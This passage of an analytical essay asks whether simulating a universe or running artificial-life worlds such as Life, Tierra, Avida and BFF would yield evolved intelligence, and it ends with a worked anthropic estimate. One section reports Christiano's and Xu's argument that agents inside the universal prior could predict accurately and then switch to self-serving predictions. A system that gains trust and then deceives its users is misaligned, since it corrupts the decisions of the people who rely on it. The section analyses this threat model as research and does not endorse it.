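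Winfield offers a simpler reason why a universe can't simulate itself. He conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system uses. By his estimate, simulating the nervous system of a tiny worm takes about 2,000 times as much energy as the living worm uses. In a two-hour game of Go, the program AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as its human opponent. These examples reflect the efficiency of present-day electronics, and AlphaGo wasn't simulating its opponent. A weather forecast uses far less energy than the weather, so the conjecture fails for simulations that leave enough out.

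These limits need not apply to simulators in another universe. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes with different physical constants and found some in which the less detailed Earth could run in real time on a modest power supply. Kipping goes further and says that if we are simulated, the physics we observe may have no bearing on the limits of the world outside. In a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, Edge and Brown (2026) object that he doesn't address the basic premise of Bostrom's argument, according to Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. Their objection is relevant to whether we live in a simulation, but it doesn't make one any easier to run in our universe.

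### Observers in low-resolution worlds

If simulated civilisations run simulations of their own, each layer has less computing power than the one above it. An audience member pointed this out to the philosopher David Chalmers at a conference, and the physicist Sean Carroll turned it into an argument in his blog post *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*.

Nested simulations must end in a bottom layer whose inhabitants can't run realistic simulations of civilisations, however powerful the top civilisation is. If every civilisation with the ability runs many simulations, most observers live in that bottom layer. Someone who assumes they are a typical observer should therefore conclude that people like us can't simulate a civilisation. This contradicts the starting premise of the argument that we live in a simulation, which is that simulating a civilisation would be easy.

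Suppose, in Kipping's model, that each civilisation that runs simulations runs 1,000, and that one simulated civilisation in ten runs its own. After several layers, about 99% of all civilisations are in the bottom one. By the third layer, each civilisation has less than a millionth of the computing power that the original one devoted to simulations.

Kipping thinks the contradiction can be partly resolved. People in the bottom layer could make very detailed simulations that fall just short of containing conscious beings, so they would still find it plausible that someone else could go further. This seems right, because the simulation argument needs only somebody to have the ability, and that could be a civilisation above us. Carroll also doubts his premises. He questions whether such simulations are easy, and sees almost no justification for assuming that we are typical. Claiming that we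 are typical also means claiming that typical observers are like us, which nobody knows.

Carroll assumes that coarse simulations can produce intelligence when he argues that most observers would live in them, so his argument isn't evidence that they can. If intelligence needs fine detail to evolve, the coarsest layers will have no observers unless programmers put them there, and most evolved observers will live in the lowest layer that is still detailed enough.

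### Whether a computer can simulate physics at all

Every estimate of the computing power a simulation needs assumes that a large enough computer could calculate what physics does. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They rely mainly on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a program and is rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements in its language can't be proved from those axioms.

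Faizal and colleagues argue that a final theory of physics would be a set of axioms of this kind, from which space and time would follow by calculation. Such a theory would therefore leave some physical facts unprovable, and they suggest the exact internal states of black holes are among them. To cover these facts, they add a rule that certifies truths no program could prove, and they believe something in nature corresponds to it. Because a simulation is a program, they conclude it would always leave out part of physics.

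They also cite undecidable problems in physics. For example, no algorithm can determine for every possible quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next.

In the short preprint *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) replies that a program can follow rules without being able to prove everything about the result. In Conway's Game of Life, no general method can tell whether a starting pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still work out each successive step of any finite pattern. To show that physics is beyond computers, Faizal and colleagues would need a natural process that has to solve an undecidable problem before it can continue. Redden says nobody has shown such a process to be physically possible.

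This reply seems decisive against the argument as it stands. The result about energy gaps concerns idealised materials of unlimited size. It doesn't prevent a program from calculating how a finite piece of matter changes over a finite time, which is what a simulation of evolution needs.

Other responses are divided. Khan's *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (2026) calls the work "genuinely important". Against Professional Philosophy's *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026) accepts that the undecidability results are profound, but objects that the appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" is closer to theology or poetry than to physics.

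Even if some physical facts were beyond computation, evolution might not depend on them, but Faizal and colleagues mention one way that intelligence could depend on them. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no program could prove, and Penrose helped develop a theory that the brain does this by using quantum effects. If they are right, a simulated brain could never match ours, however finely the program divided space and time. The usual objection is that their argument works only if mathematicians reason consistently and can know that they do. Mathematicians make mistakes, and nobody has shown that their abilities exceed those of every possible program.

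## Simulated worlds with other laws

A simulator doesn't have to copy our physics, and much simpler laws would take less computing power to run. Our existence is hardly any evidence about worlds with other laws, so we have to rely on mathematics and on experiments with simple worlds. Mathematicians can show that some of these worlds could contain very complex machinery, given a carefully arranged starting state. Nobody has shown that any of them would produce intelligence from a random start.

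### Conway's Game of Life

The best-known simple world is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced to the public. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. All the cells change together at each step, according to two rules:

- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies.
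- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

Conway chose these rules because they make the fate of a pattern hard to predict, so the game's rich behaviour is partly a result of his choice. A randomly chosen set of simple rules might produce nothing as interesting.

Conway's Game of Life has the power of a universal Turing machine, so a suitable pattern can carry out any calculation that an algorithm can (ConwayLife, *Conway's Game of Life*). If thinking is a kind of calculation, some pattern could think. Ghassaei (2020) describes a machine, built from Life cells, that behaves like one giant cell of the same game. Enough copies of it would run Life inside Life. Ghassaei also mentions William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe*, which sets out Conway's 1982 proof that Life permits patterns that copy themselves.

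In *Winning Ways*, also from 1982, Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy made the bolder claim that a large enough grid, filled at random and left for long enough, would probably come to contain intelligent patterns that reproduce. Conway's proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns a pattern that someone designed.

In *The Anthropic Principle*, Wolfram thinks that above a fairly low threshold, the vast majority of rules can support arbitrarily complex computations, which might allow something like intelligence in a vast range of universes. But a rule can support a computation even if only one starting pattern performs it, and that pattern may be extremely rare.

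### Worlds that can compute but not reproduce

A world that can compute anything may still be unable to support evolution. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove this for cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes Life. They built a one-dimensional automaton that can carry out any computation but can't sustain self-replication.

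Its working parts are moving heads that each read and write cells as a Turing machine does. A head leaves an arrow on every cell it visits. If it comes close to another head, or reaches a cell that another head has marked, it stops for good. A single head can still compute anything, but heads cannot pass information to one another, so no head can build a working copy of itself.

The proof needs a definition of self-replication that excludes mere spreading, such as dye spreading through water. Cotler and colleagues therefore require a self-replicating pattern to keep changing for at least two time steps and to produce an unlimited number of copies that go through the same changes.

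Cotler and colleagues also identify a stronger kind of universality that does guarantee self-replicators, the ability to simulate every other automaton with the same number of dimensions. The Game of Life has this ability. Nobody knows whether Rule 110, a one-dimensional automaton that can compute anything, allows self-replicators. Their finding that the ability to compute anything doesn't guarantee self-replicators weakens Wolfram's inference from computation to intelligence, at least where the intelligence has to evolve. It doesn't show how many simple worlds have this problem, because they designed their automaton to prevent copying.

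### What happens on a random grid

Between 2009 and 2011, Nathaniel Johnston ran a census of the objects that random patterns in Life leave behind. According to ConwayLife's *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search*, the project filled 20 × 20 squares at random, with about half the cells live, and let each one develop on an otherwise empty grid. At least 6.4 billion squares left about 175 billion objects, or about 27 each. Most of these remains, which enthusiasts call ash, are small patterns that stay still or repeat.

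The census covered a negligible share of the possibilities, because a 20 × 20 square has 2^400 arrangements, or about 10^120. Suppose someone filled a grid of 10^122 cells at random, one cell for each qubit in Aaronson's upper estimate for the observable universe. Any particular 20 × 20 arrangement would appear about 40 times, but a particular 21 × 21 arrangement would have about a 1 in 60 billion chance of appearing.

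The *Winning Ways* claim therefore depends on how small a pattern can be and still start an evolving population. It also depends on the surroundings, since nearby random cells would disrupt a delicate pattern almost at once. Adding a margin of ten empty cells on each side turns a 20 × 20 pattern into a 40 × 40 one, and a specific pattern of that size appears by chance once in about 10^482 positions.

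An infinite random grid contains every finite pattern, surrounded by an empty margin of any size. If Life permits intelligent patterns, some will therefore exist by chance from the first step. This resembles Koonin's proposal that an infinite universe could assemble the first cells by chance, and neither idea helps someone with a finite computer. Nobody knows what happens later on such a grid. Life Lexicon's *Conway's Game of Life* suggests that infinite random grids may stay chaotic forever, because even the rarest reaction is bound to happen somewhere.

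Sparse grids, where very few cells are live, look more promising because they have plenty of empty space. Nick Gotts studied infinite sparse grids and, according to ConwayLife's *Nick Gotts*, showed that coherent structures can emerge through self-organised construction. This is progress from a random start, but a coherent structure is still far from an evolving population.

Some people doubt that replicators would take over. A commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* suggests that a large random board might end up empty, and that stray debris might destroy most self-reproducing patterns. The blogger mmcirvin points out that patterns in Life compete only for room, not for raw materials, and that some simple patterns fill the plane as fast as the rules allow. A replicator could not outgrow them. It might outlast them if it could clear away debris or repair itself, but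 that would take a far more complex pattern than growth alone requires.

### Programs that copy themselves

Experimenters have had more success with worlds made of short computer programs, where a few instructions are enough to make a copy. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built one called Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that copied itself into nearby memory, and random errors altered some of the copies. Parasites of 45 instructions evolved that reproduced using their neighbours' copying code. Later, a program of only 22 instructions evolved that could copy itself without using another program's code.

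Avida, a similar system, gives programs extra running time if they perform useful calculations. In 2003 Lenski and his colleagues used it to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded nine logic functions, the hardest of which, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where they rewarded only EQU. The populations needed some of the simpler functions as stepping stones, though no particular one was essential.

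Both systems began with a human-written replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code instead. Its main experiments used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in BFF, a language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and separated the halves again. The instructions could overwrite either half, so programs changed themselves and each other, but nothing in the setup rewarded copying.

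Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Few of these replicators could have been present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the researchers planted one working replicator in each soup. Even with no mutations and a fixed schedule of pairings, about half the runs produced a takeover.

The choice of language made an enormous difference.

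| Language | Example of a self-copying program | Result from random code |
|---|---|---|
| A version of Forth | 1 byte | Takeover in almost every run within 1,000 rounds |
| BFF | 16 working bytes | Takeover in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds |
| RSUBLEQ4 | 25 bytes | None in billions of executions |
| SUBLEQ | 60 bytes | None in billions of executions |

The last two languages didn't produce any replicators, but they can support them, since a single planted replicator often took over the whole soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the length of the shortest replicator is a major reason none arose, though probably not the only one. Each extra byte that has to be exactly right makes a program 256 times less likely to appear by chance, so a particular 25-byte program turns up about once in 10^60 tries.

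In a follow-up, some of the same researchers questioned how much the interaction between programs helped. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a test that detects replicators directly by running a program for five generations alongside random code and checking how many bytes survive. This let them count how many programs each method tried before the first replicator appeared.

| Method | Programs tested, on average |
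|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interaction produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. With that addition, random sampling needs about one-fiftieth as many programs as interaction does. (Knierim and colleagues give a factor of 25, which seems to compare programs with pairs of programs.)

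Interaction is therefore not an especially powerful way to find replicators. But the best byte proportions came from people who knew what a replicator needs. When Knierim and colleagues used mutations that made every byte equally likely and changed about as many bytes as interaction does, they had to test between 200 million and 950 million programs, 40 to 190 times as many as with interaction. Interaction also lets a replicator spread, since isolated programs can't copy themselves over one another.

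They also tested whether replicators emerge when small copied pieces join into larger ones, much as complex organisms evolve from simpler ones. When they blocked most of this joining, replicators still appeared but could not take over. The appearance of the first replicator in these soups is therefore good evidence that copying can begin by chance in a language suited to it, but poor evidence that complexity builds up step by step.

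Replicators have also emerged without a designed ancestor in older systems. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares BFF with the work of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial life, whose self-replicating structures arose from simple elements that followed local rules. Self-replication therefore seems able to arise in several different artificial worlds, though evolving intelligence in one is a much larger task.

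### Why new abilities stop appearing

No experiment of this kind has produced anything nearly as intelligent as a crow. New kinds of program often appear quickly at first, but most later changes are variations on existing kinds.

Part of the reason is that a simple replicator often does well enough to keep out better ones. In Tierra, shorter programs could copy themselves faster, so evolution favoured them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier system, Coreworld, in which replicators of two instructions often took over. A more complex replicator that the researchers planted there eventually died out from copying errors. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instructions of a real computer chip, the Intel 8080, two-byte replicators filled the memory, and no replicator with a loop evolved.

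The worlds may also run out of useful new abilities for programs to evolve. In Avida, a program that already performs all nine functions gains nothing from performing a tenth. In BFF, a program's surroundings consist only of other short programs, and the programming language never changes. On Earth, organisms created new opportunities for one another, such as oxygen to breathe and animals to hunt.

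Size is another limit, because a 64-byte program is too small to hold a description of a brain. The entire BFF soup contains about 8 million bytes, roughly as much information as the DNA of seven *E. coli* bacteria.

Evolution sometimes continues after the first replicator appears. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 16-byte programs with the instructions of another chip, the Z80, the first replicators formed a small ecosystem of coexisting types. More robust replicators, which used the chip's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory, later replaced them. This was an improvement, but the chip's designers had already supplied the instructions that made it possible.

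These results are good evidence against the idea that any world with replicators will keep producing more complex ones, but much weaker evidence about a very large simulated world. If intelligence needs even a billionth of the organisms and time that Earth provided, every experiment so far would have failed whether or not its laws were suitable. The Avida result suggests looking in a larger world for a series of intermediate abilities, each useful on its own. Our physics evidently provided such a series for our ancestors, but nobody knows whether Life would.

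### Evolved agents in the universal prior

The expectation that intelligence will evolve in simple worlds matters most in an argument about the universal prior. The universal prior is a method of prediction that considers every program whose output matches the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, but its running time has no effect.

Some short programs simulate universes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents could evolve in such a universe and work out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make decisions. They could then arrange for their world to output accurate predictions, and later switch to predictions that served their own goals. Mark Xu develops this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The argument depends on agents evolving, though other steps are also controversial. Xu expects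 agents to evolve because he regards evolution as "a relatively simple mathematical regularity" that is likely to appear in many universes.

Xu uses Life to estimate how short such a program could be. Programmers who compete to write very short code have written Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. He starts with the 6-byte version and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8 × 8 square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output from a chosen cell. The total is 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes to allow for error.

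The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu, who says he isn't an expert, notes that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever in Life, and that HighLife, a variant in which six live neighbours also bring a dead cell to life, has a 12-cell replicator. But a pattern can grow forever by producing the same few shapes repeatedly. The HighLife replicator follows different rules from Life's, and it copies itself without the inherited variation that natural selection needs.

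Nobody can rule out the 8 × 8 guess by trying every pattern. There are 2^64 of them, or about 2 × 10^18 after removing rotations and reflections, and checking them all would take some 360 million searches the size of Johnston's. The guess is correct if a single pattern works. But if an evolving population needs a starting pattern with 1,000 cells in exactly the right state, the chance that even one 8 × 8 pattern develops into it is vanishingly small, unless Life's rules favour such patterns.

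Xu's upper limit of a thousand bytes leaves more room, enough to specify every cell in an 89 × 89 square. The self-copying patterns people have built in Life are far larger, but a program might describe their repeated parts compactly.

A better option for Xu is to leave out the pattern. A few bytes of code can fill an unlimited grid with random-looking cells, and the universal prior does not penalize a program for using more space or time. If Life permits intelligence and the cells are random enough, agents will exist somewhere on the grid. They would still have to reach the cell that the program reads, which might be extremely far away. Xu notes that very large numbers can have short descriptions, so the program could start reading very late, giving the agents time to arrive. But they would also have to survive and spread through the debris of a random grid, and nobody has shown that this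 is possible.

The argument doesn't depend on Life, however. Xu describes it as closer to an existence claim, since one suitable universe would be enough. He estimates that describing an important decision made with the universal prior takes about a million bytes, so a universe that took 10,000 bytes to describe would still be simple by comparison.

That universe could be our own. If its laws and its beginning are simple enough, a short program could simulate every quantum branch, including ours. Our existence would then support Christiano's premise that some fairly short program contains evolved agents, but not Xu's broader expectation that agents evolve in many simple universes.

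### Why we don't live in a simpler world

If much simpler worlds readily produced observers, we might expect to find ourselves in one of them. Our physics includes quantum mechanics, several kinds of force and many kinds of particle, none of which Conway's Game of Life has. On this view, the complexity of our laws is evidence that simpler worlds seldom produce observers.

Suppose every program describes a real world, weighted by the universal prior. If a Life-like world takes 100 bytes and ours takes 200, the simpler world gets about 10^241 times as much weight. If both produce observers at similar rates, almost all observers live in the simpler world. Someone who uses SSA and puts all observers in one reference class should be astonished to observe our laws, and conclude that the simpler world has very few observers or none.

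The conclusion no longer follows under SIA, because only the number of observers who share our evidence matters. The number who see laws like ours is the same whether or not anyone lives in the simpler world. SSA gives the same result if the reference class contains only observers who see our laws.

The reply also assumes that simpler worlds are real. If only one world exists, the probability that it has our laws doesn't depend on what would have happened in a world that was never created. In that case, our laws aren't evidence about whether Life could produce observers.

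It is also uncertain whether our laws are more complicated in the relevant sense. Physicists don't have a final theory whose length anyone could measure, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The difference in length between the 6-byte and 96-byte versions of Life changes its weight by a factor of about 10^217. In a language suited to quantum physics, our universe might have the shorter program.

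Even if the reply succeeds, it does not seriously threaten Christiano's premise. It counts against observers in worlds much simpler than ours, but the agents he describes could live in a universe about as complex as ours.

We might also live in a simpler world without knowing it. Xu suggests that one of the shortest programs that predict a person's behaviour may simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants in turn simulate ours. We would then observe the physics those inhabitants chose to simulate, and the basic laws could be as simple as those of the Game of Life.

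## A worked estimate from start to finish

We can combine the steps so far into one calculation for a fresh run with our own laws. Its inputs are a prior for p, the number of suitable planets in the real universe (N) and in the simulation (M), an anthropic rule, the evidence from timing, and the probability that the simulation is faithful enough. Most of the values below are illustrative. Nobody knows the right prior, and a realistic one would cover a continuous range of values instead of three.

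| Hypothesis | Chance per planet (p) | Prior | Expected intelligent species in the real universe (N × p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10^-1 | 1% | 10^19 |
| Rare | 10^-12 | 9% | 10^8 |
| Very rare | 10^-30 | 90% | 10^-10 |

The table uses N = 10^20, which has more support than the other inputs. Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, estimate that the region whose light has had time to reach us contains about 10^20 Earth-like planets, of which around 10^18 are habitable. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) estimates 5 × 10^20 rocky planets, but about 98% of them orbit red dwarfs, which leaves about 10^19 around stars more like the Sun. Using 10^18 would not change the conclusions below. The rare hypothesis would still predict a million intelligent species, and the very rare one would still predict practically none.

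### From the priors to the chance of success

For SIA, we follow Shulman and Bostrom and multiply each prior by the number of observers in our situation, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The number of observers is proportional to N × p if every intelligent species has about the same population. For SSA, with evolved observers as the reference class, we instead multiply by the chance that intelligence evolves on at least one planet. In an infinite universe, that chance is 1 under all three hypotheses.

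| Rule | Hypothesis | Prior | Multiplier | Prior × multiplier | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Easy | 0.01 | 10^19 | 10^17 | nearly 100% |
| | Rare | 0.09 | 10^8 | 9 × 10^6 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| | Very rare | 0.90 | 10^-10 | 9 × 10^-11 | about 1 in 10^27 |
| SSA, finite universe | Easy | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| | Rare | 0.09 | nearly 1 | 0.09 | 90% |
| | Very rare | 0.90 | 10^-10 | 9 × 10^-11 | about 1 in a billion |
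| SSA, infinite universe | Easy | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| | Rare | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| | Very rare | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 90% |

A simulation of one planet succeeds with probability p, so only the easy hypothesis adds noticeably to its chances. A simulation of 10^20 planets is almost certain to succeed if the easy or the rare hypothesis is true, but has a chance of only 10^-10 if the very rare hypothesis is true.

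| Rule | One simulated planet | 10^20 simulated planets |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 100% × 0.1 = 0.1 | nearly 1 |
| SSA, finite universe | 10% × 0.1 = 0.01 | 10% + 90% = nearly 1 |
| SSA, infinite universe | 1% × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1% + 9% = 0.10 |

Under SSA in a finite universe, our existence practically eliminates the very rare hypothesis, which had a prior probability of 90%. It doesn't help us choose between the other two, because both make it almost certain that somebody exists. We therefore remain unsure whether intelligence would evolve on a single planet, but can be confident that it would evolve on at least one of 10^20.

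The SIA figure of 0.1 is the value of p under the most optimistic hypothesis. If we added a fourth hypothesis with p = 1 and gave it a prior of 0.1%, taken from the "very rare" hypothesis, the SIA figure would rise to 0.55. The SSA figure for a finite universe would only double, to 0.02.

### Re-running the observable universe

The case with 10^20 simulated planets resembles a thought experiment in Frank and Sullivan's *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (2015). They estimated the value of p below which humanity is probably the only technological species the observable universe has ever produced, and put this "pessimism line" at about 2.5 × 10^-24. At that value, re-running the history of the observable universe 100 times would produce a technological species in only one of the runs.

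Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, use this line as a lower limit on p. If p were smaller, more than 99 in 100 runs would produce nobody, so they treat our existence as excluding smaller values at 99% confidence. The very rare hypothesis is far below the limit, and the rare one is far above it.

Their limit concerns which values of p fit our existence. It doesn't give a new run a 99% chance of success, since 99 of 100 new runs would fail if p were exactly at the limit. The limit also assumes that evolution could have happened only in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek defend this choice by saying that it uses all available stars, but there may be vastly more beyond what we can see. If there are, our existence no longer excludes values of p this small under SSA, and the chance of success with 10^20 simulated planets falls from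 nearly 1 to 0.10.

### Adding the timing and the fidelity

Humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period, which is somewhat surprising if intelligence evolves easily. Suppose observers are one-fifth as likely to find a date like ours under the easy hypothesis as under the other two. We multiply the probability of the easy hypothesis by 0.2 and rescale. Under SSA in a finite universe, its probability falls from 10% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2%.

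The figure of 0.2 is a compromise between differing estimates. Brewer and colleagues call our late arrival weak evidence that intelligence rarely evolves after life begins. Kipping's odds of 3 to 2 in favor of that view correspond to a factor of about 0.67. The simplest model from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which has two transitions, implies roughly 0.04. If Earth's air was unbreathable until recently, as Mills and colleagues argue, the factor could be close to 1.

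The last step is to multiply by the probability that the simulation is faithful enough, for which we can take 0.3.

| | SIA | SSA, finite universe | SSA, infinite universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the easy hypothesis after timing | nearly 100% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| One planet, after timing | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| One planet, after timing and fidelity | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.00006 |
| 10^20 planets, after timing | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.09 |
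| 10^20 planets, after timing and fidelity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Timing has almost no effect on the SIA column because its factor of 5 is tiny next to the factor of 10^11 by which SIA favors the easy hypothesis over the rare one.

Multiplying by 0.3 assumes that an unfaithful simulation never produces intelligence. If it produced intelligence with probability u, we would need to add 0.7 × u. For one planet, even a u of 0.001 would add 0.0007 and double the SSA figure for a finite universe. The multiplication also assumes that fidelity is equally likely on every hypothesis. That may be wrong, since intelligence that evolves easily might also evolve under cruder physics.

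All the planets in a simulation run on the same program and share its faults, so adding planets can't raise the chance of success above 0.3. Someone who applied the 0.3 to each planet separately would wrongly conclude that a run of 10^20 planets was almost certain to succeed.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from SSA in a finite universe, with the timing and fidelity factors included, and changes one input at a time.

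| Change | One planet | 10^20 planets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0007 | 0.3 |
| Use SIA | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Make the real universe infinite | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
| Reduce N to 10^18 | 0.0007 | 0.3 |
| Ignore timing (factor of 1) | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Strengthen timing (factor of 0.04) | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| Raise the easy prior to 10%, taking 9 points from the very rare one | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Cut the rare prior to 0.9%, giving the difference to the very rare one | 0.005 | 0.3 |
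| Reduce the fidelity probability to 0.03 | 0.00007 | 0.03 |
| Make fidelity certain | 0.002 | nearly 1 |

The number of simulated planets matters most, since going from one planet to 10^20 multiplies the chance of success by about 460. The chance stays at 0.007 between 100 planets and a billion, because 100 are enough if intelligence evolves easily and a billion are too few if it evolves rarely. It rises again only as the number approaches 10^12. The rise is uneven because the estimate uses just three values of p, and a continuous prior would make it smoother.

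For a single planet, the next most important choice is the anthropic rule, which changes the answer by a factor of 46. For 10^20 planets, SSA and SIA agree unless the real universe is far larger than the part we can see, and fidelity becomes the main uncertainty.

The second change to the prior raises the chance of success on one planet about eightfold, even though it moves credence from the rare hypothesis to the very rare one. In a finite universe, our existence rules out the very rare hypothesis, however much credence it had. The answer therefore depends on how probable the easy hypothesis is relative to the rare one, and the change has made the rare one a tenth as probable as before.

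Under SIA the priors hardly matter. Even if the easy hypothesis had a prior probability of one in a million, the chance for one planet would still be 0.03. The SIA figure depends almost entirely on fidelity and on the highest value of p we consider possible.

### Common mistakes

Four mistakes are easy to make in this calculation. The last column shows how each would change the one-planet figure under SSA in a finite universe, after adjusting for timing but before adjusting for fidelity.

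| Mistake | Number it distorts | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting our existence twice | The probability of each hypothesis | 0.002 becomes 0.1 |
| Changing the kind of simulation midway | The chance of success for a given p | 0.002 becomes 1 |
| Treating one planet and a whole universe alike | The number of simulated planets (M) | 0.002 becomes nearly 1 |
| Hiding the prior | The starting weight of each hypothesis | 0.002 becomes 0.02 if the three weights are equal |

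People count our existence twice if they multiply by the chance that somebody exists and then multiply by p because evolution succeeded on Earth in particular. These are alternative descriptions of the same evidence. Baak and Snoek come close to mixing them. They repeat Daniel Whitmire's argument that Earth, before life began, was a representative example of all Earth-like planets. Taken literally, this argument supports multiplying by p, but they calculate with the chance that evolution succeeds on at least one planet.

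Brewer and colleagues show how to avoid double counting when the evidence includes dates. Their formula for the origin of life has three factors: the chance that anyone exists, the chance that an existing observer lives at our date, and the chance that such an observer finds life starting as early as it did on Earth. Each factor is conditional on the previous ones. Two earlier formulas that seemed to conflict are both correct if the prior already includes the factors they leave out. One contained only the third factor, and the other contained the second and third. Someone whose prior already takes our existence into account should therefore leave out the first factor.

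Ignoring our existence is the opposite error. Baak and Snoek argue that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord made it in their 2018 study of the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy. In the worked example, leaving out our existence would give the same numbers as SSA in an infinite universe. The criticism is therefore fair if the universe is about as large as the part we can see, but weak under SSA if the universe is infinite.

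People usually switch from one kind of simulation to another by claiming for a fresh run the certainty that only an exact replay has. A subtler version of this mistake is to calculate p for a simulation that starts with a lifeless planet, then use the computing power needed for one that starts with nervous systems, which has a higher chance of success.

Whether intelligence is "likely" depends on whether we mean on one planet or in a whole universe, and the two are easy to confuse. Baak and Snoek estimate a 97.6% probability, given our existence, that the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is above 1. But with 10^20 suitable planets, an expected number of 1 means that p is only 10^-20, so this result doesn't show that simulating a single Earth would probably produce intelligence.

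People can use a prior without realising it. For example, Brewer and colleagues report that later work examined Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis's 2002 argument from life's early start on Earth, and found that its conclusion came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates. In the worked example, the figure of 0.001 for one planet in an infinite universe is the 1% prior multiplied by 0.1, so anyone who quotes it should also quote the 1%.
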